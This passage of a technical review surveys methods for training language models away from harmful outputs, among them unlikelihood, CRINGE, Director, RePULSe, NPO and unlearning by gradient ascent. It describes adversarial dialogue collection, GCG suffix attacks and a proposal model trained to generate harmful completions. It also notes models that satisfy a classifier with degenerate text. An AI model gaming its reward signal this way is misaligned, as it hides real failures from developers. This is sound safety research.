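Malicious sentences consist mostly of ordinary words, and He and Glass found that words frequent in their list sometimes became improbable in normal replies too, especially when the anchor term had a low weight. Gradient ascent pushes a token's logit down with strength 1 − p, so a common word with a probability of 20% gets 80% of the full push, almost as much as a rare insult.

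The solution was to apply no negative gradient to "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end marker. In "i hate you", training then penalises only "hate", which is enough to make the whole sentence rare. But another hostile verb could replace "hate", and a test with a fixed list of sentences would detect the new sentence only if it was on the list.

He and Glass also used negative training against dull replies. During training, any greedily decoded reply that made up more than a set share of recent replies became a negative example. On Switchboard, the most frequent reply's share fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in human conversation. Some replies were at first long and ungrammatical, because every negative example contained the end marker and the model had learned to avoid it. Reducing the penalty on the end marker to a tenth helped, though some replies were still unrelated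 to the input. Human raters preferred the retrained Switchboard model's reply in 36.4% of comparisons and the original's in 18.3%, with ties in the rest.

These negative examples were the model's most probable outputs, so training against them made other replies more probable, both sensible and incoherent, as the softmax calculation predicts.

### Baked-in safety and adversarial conversations

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, replaced unsafe replies in the training data instead of penalising them. They used BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained on Reddit discussions and then on smaller sets of politer conversations. A classifier checked each training example. If it labelled the last message or the reply as unsafe, they replaced the reply with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" followed by one of 1,087 harmless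 topics. They then trained the model on the modified data in the ordinary way.

Xu and colleagues called this "baked-in" safety, because the finished model needs no separate filter. The method raises the probability of safe replies and only indirectly lowers that of unsafe ones. Their other three methods for making the model's own replies safer were filtering the training data, blocking listed words during decoding, and adding labels to the input to request a safe or calm style. None of the four uses an unlikelihood loss or gradient ascent on unsafe replies.

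When the original model replied to Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies as unsafe. Fine-tuning with baked-in safety reduced this to 0.9%, but the model now changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies. It did so in only 0.2% of its replies to conversations between crowdworkers, who were told to avoid toxic language. Human raters found the fine-tuned model about as engaging as the original.

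The improvement was smaller when people judged replies in 180 conversations designed to provoke the chatbot. They rated 55.0% of the original model's replies as acceptable and 75.6% of the fine-tuned model's. A version trained with baked-in safety from the start had 0.1% of its Reddit replies flagged, but people accepted 68.3% of its replies in the adversarial test. The difference between this version and the fine-tuned one could be chance, but both gave many more unsafe replies than the automatic test suggested. The original model reached 87.2% with a separate filter that changed the subject whenever the classifier detected an unsafe message.

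In the word-blocking experiment, blocking one list of offensive words removed them from the replies completely, but the share of flagged replies fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model could still compose unsafe replies from safe words. However, most of the flagged replies had contained none of the listed words to begin with, since only 1.7% of all the original replies did. If blocking left the other replies unchanged, at most about half of the replies that had contained a listed word were replaced by other flagged replies.

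The adversarial conversations came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Xu and colleagues created it by asking crowdworkers to talk naturally to a chatbot while trying to provoke it, and to mark each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

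For negative training, the dataset has an advantage over collections of insults written by people, because its unsafe replies come from a chatbot and include the conversations that led to them. Xu and colleagues used the data to train a better filter, which raised the share of acceptable replies to 94.4%. Two later methods used positive and negative examples from the dataset to train the chatbot itself.

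### Director

In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) built a classifier into the language model. The network has two output layers, called heads. One computes the usual next-token probabilities, and the other estimates for each possible next token whether it would keep the reply acceptable. The classifier head learns from labelled examples, with each token of a bad reply counting as bad. During decoding, the two outputs are multiplied:

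p(i) = p_LM(i) × p_class(i)^γ / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

The exponent γ sets the strength of the classifier and was 5 in the best safety model. Anyone who runs the model themselves can switch the classifier off by setting γ to 0.

Because Director rates each token separately, it can suppress several harmful alternatives together. In the earlier example, after a harmful opening, the refusal has 20%, harmful A 5%, harmful B 70% and the harmless token 5%. Suppose γ = 1 and the classifier head gives safe tokens 0.9 and harmful ones 0.1. The combined probability of A and B then falls from 75% to 25%. If the classifier head gives A 0.1 but B 0.9, the combined probability is still 73.8%, because the probability A loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. This formula has no squeezing effect, but a harmful token that the classifier head rates as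 safe still gains probability.

A labelled reply gives a label for only one token at each position, so the model has to generalise to rate every other token, which is difficult. Arora and colleagues found that pulling the ratings of these unlabelled tokens towards 0.5 during training raised the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 93.3%.

In one experiment, a chatbot with 400 million parameters replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. The original model often answered insults with insults, and a classifier rated 60.7% of its replies safe. Reranking, which generates several candidate replies and picks the one a classifier rates best, raised this to 74.6%. According to the paper's appendix, the same classifier was used for reranking and for evaluation. If so, the classifier rated every candidate unsafe for about a quarter of the prompts, so reranking could not help with those.

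Human raters were much stricter than the classifier, which missed many replies that they found unsafe. In a sample of 150 prompts, they considered 107 of Director's replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the original model's (36%), so Director's advantage is well supported.

The training data also suited the test unusually well. Most of the labelled messages came without a surrounding conversation, so Arora and colleagues used each message as both the prompt and the reply. A toxic message therefore became an example of a chatbot repeating the offensive words in its prompt, which was a typical fault of the original model.

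### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, used negative examples without adding a second head. Their method adapts the contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues to replies that have no correct token to compare with. At each position, the CRINGE loss sets the negative token aside, takes the k most probable others, and samples one of them according to their probabilities. The safety experiments used k = 5. The loss is

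L = log(1 + exp(z⁻ − z⁺)), where z⁻ is the logit of the negative token and z⁺ the logit of the sampled one.

Adolphs and colleagues add this loss, with a weight α, to ordinary training on good replies.

One gradient step on the CRINGE loss lowers the negative token's logit by η·p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), raises the sampled token's logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The size of the change depends on the two tokens' relative probabilities, whereas with the unlikelihood loss it depends only on the negative's probability. If the negative has a probability of 1% and the sampled token 4%, CRINGE lowers the negative's logit by 0.2η and unlikelihood lowers it by 0.01η. But if the negative is a harmful opening at 0.1% and the sampled token is a refusal at 99.9%, both losses lower it by only 0.001η. Like unlikelihood, CRINGE does little about a rare harmful opening when the model is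 already almost certain to refuse.

The sampled token can itself be harmful, and the loss then raises its probability. In the four-token example after a harmful opening, a training step against A samples B as the alternative 74% of the time. With η = 1, sampling B raises the total probability of harmful tokens from 75.0% to 76.1%. Sampling the refusal lowers it to 71.6%, and sampling the harmless token lowers it to 72.1%. The average over the three draws, weighted by their probabilities, is 74.9%, so A becomes less probable but the model is still about as likely to continue harmfully. Gradient ascent raised the total to 82.8% in the same example. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to offer reasonable alternatives.

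Their iterative procedure can partly correct this. After a first round of training, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and a second round of training includes them. If B has become the usual reply, it appears among the new replies and can become a negative example. This works only if the model generates B in that round and the classifier labels it as bad.

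Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on the same chatbot and toxic Wikipedia comments. They reused the reranker result from Arora and colleagues but trained their own version of Director. The table shows the share of replies judged safe by the classifier from the Director experiments and by Perspective, a separate toxicity-scoring service.

| Method | Director's test classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
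| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Reranker | 74.6% | not reported |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE with relabelling | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier that produced this score also labelled the model's replies for the second round of training. Perspective was not used in training. On its scores, CRINGE still beats unlikelihood, but by 6 percentage points instead of 13, and it no longer beats Director. In separate tests, CRINGE beat unlikelihood by about 4 points at avoiding contradictions and by very little at learning from general user feedback.

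The training that made replies safer did not worsen ordinary conversation, at least by the measure Adolphs and colleagues used. The word overlap between the chatbot's replies and human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 15.9 before training and 16.6 after CRINGE with relabelling. In the published examples, the CRINGE model answered several toxic comments by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, sometimes adding a question about pets. In these cases, at least, a harmless reply had replaced an insult as the most probable one.

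The experiments by Adolphs and colleagues cannot show what happened to less probable replies because they used beam search, which kept the ten most probable partial replies at each step and returned the best complete one. Like greedy decoding, beam search always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A toxic reply with a probability of one in a thousand would almost never appear in such a test, and it would not become a negative example in the relabelling round if that round also used beam search.

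## Finding harmful completions that the model rarely samples

A completion can become a negative example only if someone writes it, collects it or samples it from a model. Each method misses some harmful text, and the missed text can gain the probability that training removes from the negative examples.

### Four sources of negative examples

The simplest source is a written list, such as the 500 malicious sentences of He and Glass. A list can include sentences that a model would produce once in a million draws, because they don't have to be sampled from the model first. But it covers only what its writers thought of, and it may include sentences that the model would practically never produce. Gradient ascent on those sentences mostly moves probability between other outputs.

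Datasets of harmful text are larger and often include the request or conversation that led to each harmful answer. Examples include Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and the "forget sets" used in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. These datasets stay fixed while the model changes, so they may lack the harmful answers the model prefers after some training. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to DPO in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, arguing that it may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing or rare in its preference pairs.

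Developers can instead sample from the model itself and keep the completions that a judge classifies as harmful. The relabelling round of the CRINGE loss works this way, as does adversarial training, in which developers first search for prompts that provoke harmful answers and then train against those answers. These negatives reflect the model's current faults, but mainly the common ones, so developers collect very few of the harmful completions that the model rarely samples.

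A proposal model is a second model that samples outputs the main model rarely produces. It can supply these as negative examples at every training step and adapt as the main model changes. It still misses any kind of harmful text that it has not learned to produce or that its scoring function does not flag.

### How on-policy training runs out of negatives

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, it takes 10,000 samples on average to get one negative example. One of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues described below used 250 samples per training step, so at that rate about 97.5% of steps would contain no harmful answer. If training then lowered the probability to 1 in 100,000, each further negative example would take ten times as many samples.

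A calculation with two possible answers shows how much this slows training. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability p and otherwise refuses, and the reward for refusing is one point higher. On average, one step of reinforcement learning lowers the harmful answer's logit by η·p(1 − p) and raises the refusal's logit by the same amount. The unlikelihood loss gives the same update without the factor 1 − p, so both updates shrink at the same rate as p approaches zero.

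With η = 0.01, reducing the harmful probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about 45,000 such steps, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 450,000. Gradient ascent on a harmful answer supplied at every step takes about 115 steps for each tenfold reduction. These counts leave out the effect of shared parameters.

### Training on the worst-scoring samples

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives more weight to bad outcomes. A common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes. The risk level sets that fraction, so a level of 0.1 averages the worst 10% and a level of 1 gives the ordinary average.

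*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies this to text generation. The method generates a completion for each prompt in a sampled batch and eventually updates the model using only the completions with the lowest returns. Training starts with the whole batch, so that the model also learns from successes, and gradually reduces the selection to the chosen fraction.

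One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score of GPT-2's continuations was −1.16 after standard reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Perplexity on positive reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4. With the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the score improved from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

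These results concern difficult prompts more than rare completions. A batch contains one completion per sampled prompt, so the lowest scores tend to come from prompts that are already negative or toxic. A harmful answer that the model gives to an ordinary prompt once in 10,000 draws can be selected only if the model happens to sample it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, come closer to focusing on the worst completions for a single prompt. They sample several completions per prompt and train a small network to predict the score that separates the worst fraction from the rest. The language model takes the risk level as an additional input, so users can change it without retraining.

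Their experiments confirm that emphasising bad samples in training improves the model's worst answers. They trained the small model Pythia-70M on a safety task with 19 categories of harm and compared their method with that of Chaudhary and colleagues. With Chaudhary's method, the worst 20% of answers had an average harmlessness score of 5.57 after training at risk level 0.9 and 8.48 after training at 0.1. The risk-conditioned model scored 8.54, and the untrained model scored −2.83.

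The lowest risk level Liu and colleagues use in training is 0.1, which keeps the worst 10% of samples. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the worst 10% of 10,000 samples contains one harmful answer and 999 harmless ones. A risk level of 0.0001 would isolate the harmful answer but discard the other 9,999 samples. Risk-sensitive training changes how much each sample counts, so it works only if the main model produces the harmful answer in the first place.

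An earlier method for simulated environments avoided the waste by changing the environment so that failures became more common. Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires a setting developers can adjust to produce bad outcomes directly. A language model answering a fixed prompt has no such setting.

### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues presented their alternative, RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences"), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It trains a proposal model alongside the main model. It takes the following steps for each batch of prompts.

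1. The proposal model generates several completions per prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. These scores are the basis for updating the proposal model, so that it produces low-reward completions more reliably.
3. The same completions receive importance weights, which correct for the difference between the proposal model and the distribution it should imitate.
4. The main model generates its own completions, which the reward model also scores.
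5. The main model is updated to raise its average reward and to lower the log-probability of the weighted completions from the proposal model.

Zhao and colleagues use REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, for the reward part of the loss, which serves as the anchor term. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each completion's log-probability by that completion's reward minus a baseline. The baseline here is the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt.

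The distribution that the proposal model should imitate is called the target. For a prompt x and a completion y with reward r, it is

σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−β·r(x, y)), where p is the main model.

The exponential factor gives more weight to completions with low rewards, and β determines how strongly. The factor p gives more weight to completions that the main model is still relatively likely to produce. Suppose a model refuses with probability 99.99% and otherwise gives harmful answer A or B. The table shows the target for β = 3 alongside an imperfect proposal model.

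| | Refusal | Harmful A | Harmful B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the main model | 99.99% | 0.008% | 0.002% |
| Reward | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Probability in the target | 5.8% | 75.4% | 18.8% |
| Probability in the proposal model | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Target divided by proposal | 0.14 | 1.51 | 1.88 |

The main model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws. A perfect proposal model would give a harmful answer in 94% of draws, and even the imperfect one does so in 60%.

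The last row of the table gives the importance weights before normalisation. In practice, the target probabilities can't be calculated because that would require a sum over all possible completions. The method instead calculates p × exp(−β·r) / q for each sampled completion, where q is the completion's probability in the proposal model, and divides each result by the total over the samples for that prompt. If five samples consist of two refusals, two copies of A and one of B, the refusals together get 5.6% of the weight, the two copies of A together get 58.1%, and B gets 36.3%.

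Weights can correct the proportions of completions that the proposal model samples, but they can't account for completions it never samples. Because the weights are normalised, they add up to one even when all five draws are refusals, and the added term then lowers the probability of refusing. This would happen almost always if the main model served as its own proposal, since only about one in 2,000 sets of five draws would include a harmful answer.

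The complete loss for the main model is

L = L_r + α × (weighted average of log p(y | x) over the proposal model's completions).

L_r is the reinforcement learning loss, and the gradient treats the weights as constants. Minimising the second term is gradient ascent on the negatives. Zhao and colleagues prefer this term to the unlikelihood loss because unlikelihood penalises improbable tokens weakly. They generally got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values lowered the average return too much, while lower values reduced bad outputs less.

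An earlier version used REINFORCE instead of gradient ascent on the proposal model's completions, with their average reward as the baseline. This failed because nearly all the completions were bad, so the better half of them scored above the baseline and gained probability. The main model soon learned to produce completions that were bad but not the worst. Gradient ascent avoids this because it lowers the probability of every weighted completion.

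### Covering many kinds of harmful output

An attacker needs only one harmful answer, and a model trained for high reward may do well with one good answer per prompt. A proposal model for negative training has the harder task of finding many different harmful answers. If it produces only one, training lowers that answer's probability, and another harmful answer may gain some of what it lost.

The target adjusts to such a transfer. If A falls to 0.001% and B rises to 0.009%, B's share of the target rises from 18.8% to 84.8%. Later training then concentrates on B, as long as the proposal model can produce it. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that a target based on the original model, which doesn't adjust, performed worse.

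To encourage coverage, they train the proposal model q to minimise the KL divergence from the target to q. This divergence averages over completions drawn from the target, so it becomes very large if q almost never produces a completion that is common under the target. The reverse divergence averages over q's own completions, so it hardly penalises omissions. In the example, a proposal model that always produced A would have an infinite divergence in the first direction but only 0.28 in the reverse direction.

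The method has to estimate this average from the proposal model's own samples, which reintroduces part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that, with a simple version of the update, if all samples for a prompt were identical, their weights still added up to one and the update made that completion even more probable. The proposal model could then end up producing only one output. Their preferred update, adapted from a method called contrastive twist learning, subtracts a second weighted average. When all samples are identical, the two averages cancel and the model doesn't change. This keeps the update from reinforcing a completion just because it fills the sample, but it doesn't find completions missing from the sample.

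They also tried a target that weights every completion below a reward threshold by its probability and excludes all others. This target matches the definition of harmful probability more closely but worked less well. If no sample falls below the threshold, the proposal model has nothing to learn from. With the exponential target, it can first learn to produce slightly worse answers and then harmful ones.

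### The two-token experiment

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues tracked, throughout training, the exact probability of producing one of the 19 listed tokens.

Two standard reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, while average reward was almost the same for all methods. This is the pattern we would expect from the shortage of negative examples. The calculation includes listed outputs that never appeared in any sample.

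However, the total covers only the listed tokens. Near the end of training, the main model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", while the proposal model followed the same words with a mild vulgarity that is not on the list. The experiment therefore shows that the listed words became less likely, but not whether toxic completions as a whole did. The repetitive answers also show that training can easily satisfy a toxicity classifier without producing sensible text.

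In a variant with a strong KL penalty, the main model wrote more natural completions such as "good man" and "world leader". RePULSe still led to a lower probability of listed words than REINFORCE with a modified reward, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

### Experiments with SmolLM and Llama

Zhao and colleagues then trained two instruction-following models on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful answers. They counted an output as bad if its reward score fell below a threshold. After reading examples, they set the thresholds low enough that most completions below them were clearly bad. Low thresholds miss some harmful answers, but they also exclude much of the nonsense and irrelevant text that scores poorly.

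| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum completion length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | below −5 | below −7 |
| Samples per training step | 250 | 80 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Test samples per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE and two further baselines. One baseline changed the reward to r − c·exp(−βr), where c is a constant, which penalizes low-scoring completions much more heavily but doesn't make them easier to find. The other used RePULSe's loss with the main model as its own proposal. They show that these two baselines are equivalent on average for a single prompt. Comparing them with the full method therefore tests whether the learned proposal model improves the results.

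RePULSe samples from two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. For a fair comparison, all methods used the same total number of samples, so the main model got half as many updates under RePULSe (two passes through the prompts) as under the baselines (four passes).

The main results compare average return with the share of bad outputs. A method's best settings are those that none of its other settings beats on both measures. For SmolLM, RePULSe's best settings improved on the baselines' best settings in the range where bad outputs were rare. For Llama, they also gave a better trade-off. The advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates.

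Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return of the worst samples, and RePULSe gave the better trade-off on this measure too. They chose the size of this group so that its rewards resembled those below the thresholds. The group was the worst 0.01% of samples for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama, so bad outputs were probably about that rare. At 0.01%, the 50,000 test samples from one SmolLM run would contain only about five bad outputs, which makes the averaging over ten runs important.

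This is more direct evidence about the total harmful probability than a test on known negatives would give. The test completions are sampled from the main model on new prompts, and any completion that scores below the threshold counts as bad, whether or not it resembles a training example. If training had only moved probability from one low-scoring answer to another, the share of bad outputs would not have fallen. But the test would not detect a shift to harmful answers that score just above the threshold.

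The published examples suggest that much of the probability went to refusals or evasions. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained SmolLM answered that it was a conversational AI without personal experiences or emotions, while its proposal model called the request a great question and began to describe methods. On harmless prompts, the proposal models tended to produce nonsense, so part of the training lowered the probability of poor answers rather than dangerous ones.

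Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that provokes a harmful answer when added to a prompt. They used ten prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 samples fell below the reward threshold. The test is demanding because an answer with a probability of 0.07% has an even chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. RePULSe seemed to lower the success rate, but the outcome on one prompt changes a single run's rate by ten percentage points.

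### Limits of the evidence

The models are small, and completions of 20 or even 100 tokens are too short to test whether a long answer becomes harmful later on. The same reward model also guides the training and identifies the bad outputs in the evaluation. If the main model learned to write harmful text that this reward model rates too highly, both the average return and the share of bad outputs would look better than they should.

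The KL penalty also limits how far standard reinforcement learning can lower the probability of harmful completions, even with unlimited training. Zhao and colleagues weighted the penalty at 0.2 for SmolLM and 2 for Llama, relatively high values that let training come close to convergence with limited computing power. In a model trained to the best possible return, a completion's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 2, if a bad answer scores ten points below a good one, training reduces its odds relative to the good one only about 150-fold. Any method that lowers the probability of harmful completions further must accept a lower return.

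With weaker penalties, convergence took longer and RePULSe's smaller number of updates became a handicap. It could still outperform baselines that had gone through the prompts twice, but it did far worse than those that had gone through them four times. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to regain its advantage with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

The proposal model may also produce too few negatives. It can start as a copy of the main model, so if the main model almost never produces harmful text, the proposal model won't at first either. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a well-trained starting model may give the proposal model little to learn from, and that larger experiments may need additional ways of exploring. The method may therefore be hardest to use on safety-trained models, for which rare harmful completions are the main remaining problem.

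If the proposal model learns its task, developers have trained a model to produce harmful output. That output generally declines as the main model improves, but a capable version could do damage if someone stole or published it. Zhao and colleagues argue that this adds little new risk, because ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed would have a similar effect. Their argument holds for the technique, but a developer using RePULSe would still have to protect the proposal model.

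Angell and colleagues (2026) make harmful answers more common by steering the model's internal activations, without training a second model. They use the steered model only to estimate the probability of harmful answers, but its outputs could in principle also serve as negative examples.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts instead of completions. Its method, RareTrap, moves step by step towards prompts that cause more severe behaviour and tracks how probable those prompts are under a specified distribution. RareTrap measures risk and doesn't train the model, but the paper suggests that developers could direct safety training at the prompts it finds. RePULSe works with any set of prompts, so its proposal model could then search for rare harmful answers to them.

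## Training large models on harmful completions without preferred answers

RePULSe needs a second model to find its negative examples, but developers often have harmful answers already. Users report them, and red teams collect them by deliberately provoking bad behaviour. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (NeurIPS 2024), Yao, Xu and Liu argue for training on these answers alone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also needs good answers, which people often have to write, whereas a model without safety training can generate harmful ones automatically. Yao, Xu and Liu also argue that a harmful output often does more damage than good outputs can make up for, so a developer with few resources should stop the harmful ones first.

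A harmful answer contains no information about what the model should produce instead. Yao and colleagues accept this drawback and count any harmless output, including nonsense, as a success.

### Gradient ascent with random answers

Their loss has three terms, each with its own weight:

L = a × (log-probability of the harmful answer) + b × (ordinary loss on random answers) + c × (KL divergence on normal prompts)

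Minimising the first term is gradient ascent on the loss for the harmful answer's tokens. The second term trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated answers from a harmless dataset. The third keeps the model close to the original on normal prompts.

Yao and colleagues trained three models on harmful question-and-answer pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and took their normal prompts from a set of factual questions. After the loss on the harmful answers had become abnormally high, they kept training for three to five times as many batches. For 200 unseen harmful prompts, the table shows the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

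| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | With random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

The outputs were mostly whitespace or meaningless strings. For four of the six retrained models, more than 80% of the generated text was one repeated character. Training on random answers did not reliably prevent this. It restored varied text in OPT-1.3B, but in Llama 2 the repetition appeared only when Yao and colleagues added the random answers. The random answers helped more clearly on normal questions, where a reward model scored all three models higher with the random-answer term than without it. The 2023 version of the paper already credits the term with preserving normal behaviour.

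In this experiment, most of the removed probability went to harmless text. The moderation model had learned from the same dataset as the negatives, so it should recognise similar harmful answers well, but one answer per prompt gives little evidence about rare harmful answers. The judge's rules also affect the results when answers no longer fit their prompts. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) has GPT-4 count an irrelevant answer as harmful if it gives detailed help with another harmful request.

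Yao and colleagues also compared their method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B. Gradient ascent took about 2% of RLHF's computing time and gave harmful answers to 3% of unseen prompts, against 7.5% for RLHF. But the gradient ascent model mostly repeated a single character, while the RLHF model still wrote varied text. With random answers added to the training, the text was varied and the harmful share was 7%, close to RLHF's. When they replaced the random answers with a fixed refusal, the share was 3% and the text stayed varied, but this version no longer uses harmful answers alone.

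### Why unlimited ascent destroys fluency

Gradient ascent keeps pushing on tokens that are already improbable. Each push also changes weights that produce ordinary text, and the changes accumulate.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They illustrate it with a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a set of weights to get each class's logit. Once the unwanted class has a probability near zero, there is almost nothing left to unlearn, but the gradient for its weights stays at approximately x, so every step still moves the weights by about the same distance.

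Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a dataset of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns all the authors and then has to forget some. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it began to produce gibberish. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after the sixth training step and then got sharply worse. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in the right time to stop.

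Published outputs from other unlearning experiments show similar damage. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), one model answers a question about killing people with a row of # signs, and a question about stealing money with the remark that it is probably illegal. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) includes an answer in which the model repeats a refusal until the word order breaks down and it proposes to "topic something else".

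### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues derive their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), from DPO. Let r(y) be a completion's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the reference model, π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). For one pair, the DPO loss is

−(1/β) log σ(β log r(preferred) − β log r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Without a preferred answer, only the second part remains. Since −log σ(−β log r) equals log(1 + r^β), this gives

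L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β).

The constant 2 makes the initial push as strong as in gradient ascent. The derivative of this loss with respect to log r is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The reference model is frozen, so log r changes only through log π. NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by

W = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref and W is 1. W approaches zero as the completion becomes less probable than it was in the reference model, and the parameter β determines how quickly this happens.

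| Completion's probability relative to the reference | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 | W with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | practically 0 | 0.00002 | 0.48 |

As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so W also approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For any β above 0, the NPO loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss can fall without limit.

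The ratio compares the probabilities of whole completions, so the push fades sooner on long ones. If each token in a hundred-token answer loses only about a fifth of its probability, the whole answer falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ of its original probability. At β = 0.1, that already removes more than four fifths of the push.

NPO scales its push by how far a completion's probability has fallen from its starting value, so a harmful opening that starts at 0.1% gets the full push at first. The unlikelihood loss starts out weak on such rare completions. In the earlier example with two possible answers and η = 0.01, gradient ascent took about 115 steps for each tenfold reduction. NPO with β = 0.1 takes about 120 steps for the first, 140 for the second and 160 for the third. With β = 1, it takes about 280, 2,300 and 22,600.

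Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the initial weights grows linearly with the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only logarithmically. This drift is slow enough for an anchor term to compensate.

The weight W changes the size of the update but not its direction, so NPO has the same squeezing effect as gradient ascent, and its first step is identical. NPO protects the model from collapse, but it can still move probability to another harmful answer.

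On TOFU, Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared each trained model with one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no clear difference between the two (p > 0.05). For forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO with an anchor term was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability. With a heavier anchor term, it also passed for 50% and 90%. When asked about a forgotten author, the NPO model gave fluent answers with wrong details.

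A fluent answer with wrong details is the ideal outcome when a model is trained to forget a fictitious biography, but it may be a failure when the request is harmful. Instructions with different details can still be harmful, and so can an insult in different words. TOFU contains no harmful answers, so results on it can't show whether a model trained this way would still produce them.

NPO remains a standard method, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent. The best early evidence on harmful text comes from an experiment published a month before NPO that tested the same loss under another name.

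### Contrasting harmful answers with the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, considered the loss log(1 + r^β) and rejected it as too damaging. They also distrusted the preferred answers in public datasets, some of which were themselves toxic. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), keeps the human-labelled harmful answers but compares them with several answers that the model has written itself:

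L = −log σ((β/K) Σ log r(yᵢ) − α log r(y⁻))

Here y⁻ is the harmful answer, y₁ to y_K are the model's own answers to the same prompt, and r is again the probability relative to the reference model. The formula allows a different reference model for each term, but the experiments use the original model for both. The gradient lowers the log-probability of the harmful answer with strength α and raises that of each of the model's own answers with strength β/K. A common factor shrinks both changes as the gap between the two terms widens.

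The averaging limits the damage from a bad sample. The main experiment used K = 11, so a harmful answer among the eleven gets only an eleventh of the upward push. Duan and colleagues found that small values of K made the model less helpful.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model without safety training, and used about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored the harmfulness of answers to 1,582 test prompts, with lower scores for less harmful answers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's to measure how often they were better.

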